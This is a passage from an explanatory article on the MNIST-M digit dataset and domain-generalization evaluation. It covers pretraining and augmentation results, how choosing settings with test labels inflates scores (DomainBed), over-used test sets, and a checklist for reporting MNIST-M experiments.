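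The difference may come from the data. Most of the 168 pairs came from five collections in which the researchers controlled which combinations of properties appeared in training, so different shifts used the same kinds of picture. Results on three field collections (iWildCam, Camelyon17 and satellite pictures) were less consistent:

| Training | Controlled collections (%) | Field collections (%) |
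|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 from scratch | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| The same, with random image changes | 69.8 | 51.2 |
| ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| The same, with random image changes | 83.7 | 68.3 |

The rows with image changes show averages over four sets of changes. Without pretraining, the changes raised scores by more than 7 points on the controlled collections and lowered them by almost 3 on the field data. With pretraining, they raised scores on both. Seven general models used without further training, including GPT-4o from 2024, averaged 82.3 percent on the controlled collections and 32.2 percent on the field data.

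### Choosing settings with the target labels

Every training method has settings, such as the step size or the strength of a penalty. Choosing them by accuracy on the target data makes a method look better than it is. Suppose someone tries 20 settings that are all equally good on average, and chance makes their MNIST-M scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will be about 3.7 points above the average, but a fresh run with the same settings would usually lose that advantage. If the ordinary network used for comparison was run only once, the 3.7 points would look like an effect of the method. Volpi and colleagues avoided this by reporting results for all 44 of their combinations.

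Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much selection matters. They built DomainBed, a program that compares methods under the same conditions, and used it to train 45,900 networks on seven data sets with ordinary training and eight methods designed for domain generalization. Each method got 20 random settings. On Colored MNIST, the rule for choosing among them decided the outcome:

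| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training (%) | Invariant risk minimization (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

These are averages over three environments, each used once as the test, so they aren't comparable with the Colored MNIST scores given earlier. The advantage of invariant risk minimization is nearly 12 points when networks are chosen by their accuracy on the test environment. It shrinks to about 2 points when they are chosen by leaving out each training environment in turn, and it disappears when they are chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. When the test environment is the one with reversed colours, colour still predicts the label in the other two, so choosing by accuracy on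 those favours networks that use colour.

Averaged over the seven data sets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three rules. With settings chosen on held-out training images, ordinary training scored 67.0 percent and the best alternative 67.2. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude that improvement is impossible. They recommend that every method come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers label any result chosen with test data.

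DomainBed and the study by Wiles and colleagues both found that the more specialized methods add little. Wiles and colleagues also report large gains over ordinary training from pretraining and altering the training images. This is consistent with DomainBed's results, because its ordinary networks already used both, except on the two MNIST data sets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points to pretraining as a remaining weakness in DomainBed's rules, because pretrained weights may already carry information about the test images.

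### Over-used test sets

Researchers who compare methods on the same test images for many years may end up with methods that suit those images. Accuracy then falls on new images, even ones from the same distribution. The 50,000 MNIST digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered can be used to check for this directly, because they came from the same process as the official test digits and nobody had tuned a method on them. LeNet-5's error rate was about a quarter of a percentage point higher on the recovered digits than on the official ones, and the margins of error just overlap. The loss of accuracy on MNIST-M is much larger, usually 35 percentage points or more.

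The ranking of methods was also almost the same on the recovered digits. The best model on the official test, with an error rate of 0.24 percent, was still the best on the recovered digits, at 0.32 percent. Yadav and Bottou explain that comparing two classifiers on the same images removes much of the random variation that comes from the choice of images. In their example, one classifier misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170, and their separate margins of error overlap. But if 40 of the errors are unique to the first classifier and 10 to the second, the difference of 30 is more than four times its standard deviation of √50, or about 7, so the second classifier is almost certainly better on such digits.

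People have also compared methods on the same 9,001 MNIST-M test images for more than a decade. Researchers could make 50,000 more by blending the recovered digits with new photo patches. A gap between scores on the old and new images would show how much repeated use of the test set has inflated the published results.

### Using MNIST-M well

A useful MNIST-M experiment needs little extra computing, but it needs a fuller report than most papers give:

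1. Name the file or script that supplied the images, the number of images, and every change to the pixels. *Domain Adaptation via Rebalanced Sub-domain Alignment* (2023) made its own version in which odd digits are three times as common as even ones in the source, with the reverse in the target. Its scores are not comparable with those from the original release. Small details count too. A rounding error left MNIST digits half a pixel off-centre on average, and Yadav and Bottou found that training on correctly centred digits gave substantially worse results on the official test.
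2. Choose settings without MNIST-M labels, and report how many settings were tried.
3. Give the MNIST accuracy next to the MNIST-M accuracy, with the average and spread over several random seeds. If the standard deviation is 2 points and each method has five runs, a difference of less than about 2.5 points could easily be chance. Comparing two networks on the same images does not remove this variation between runs.
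4. Report accuracy separately for dark, mid-grey and bright patches. Test a network trained on labelled MNIST-M images on the same groups, to show how many errors come from digits that are simply hard to see.
5. Add a test with a background shortcut, which MNIST-M lacks, and report the background-follow rate. Hidayat's reserved photographs would be suitable.
6. Train with the same method on photographs and report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or the background gap on ImageNet-9.

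MNIST-M is now too easy for comparing adaptation methods. *Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation* reached 85.5 percent in 2016 using unlabelled target images, and the best later methods match training with labels. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Similarity Learning* (2017) explains that PixelDA scores so high partly because it learns to turn images from one set into images resembling the other, which is how MNIST-M was made. Real shifts seldom come from a single fixed operation on each pixel, so a high score on MNIST-M is weak evidence that a method would work on them.

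MNIST-M still separates methods well when they train without target images. Scores in the single-source protocol range from about 53 to 88 percent, well below the ceiling. But randomly recolouring the training images is almost the same operation as difference blending on a plain patch, so a high score may partly reflect training changes that happen to resemble the test shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out this kind of prior knowledge on artificial data sets. For example, they would not allow rotated training images in a test on rotated digits. A fair comparison should at least state which changes to the training images reverse polarity.

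MNIST-M is also useful for testing theory because researchers can control the shift exactly. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) mixes MNIST and MNIST-M in both the source and the target. MNIST-M images make up one twelfth of the source zeros, and their share rises by a twelfth with each digit. The target gets the remaining images, so no kind of image is more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source. Importance weighting works on these mixtures, though it is impossible between plain MNIST and MNIST-M, and researchers can compare a theoretical bound with the measured error.
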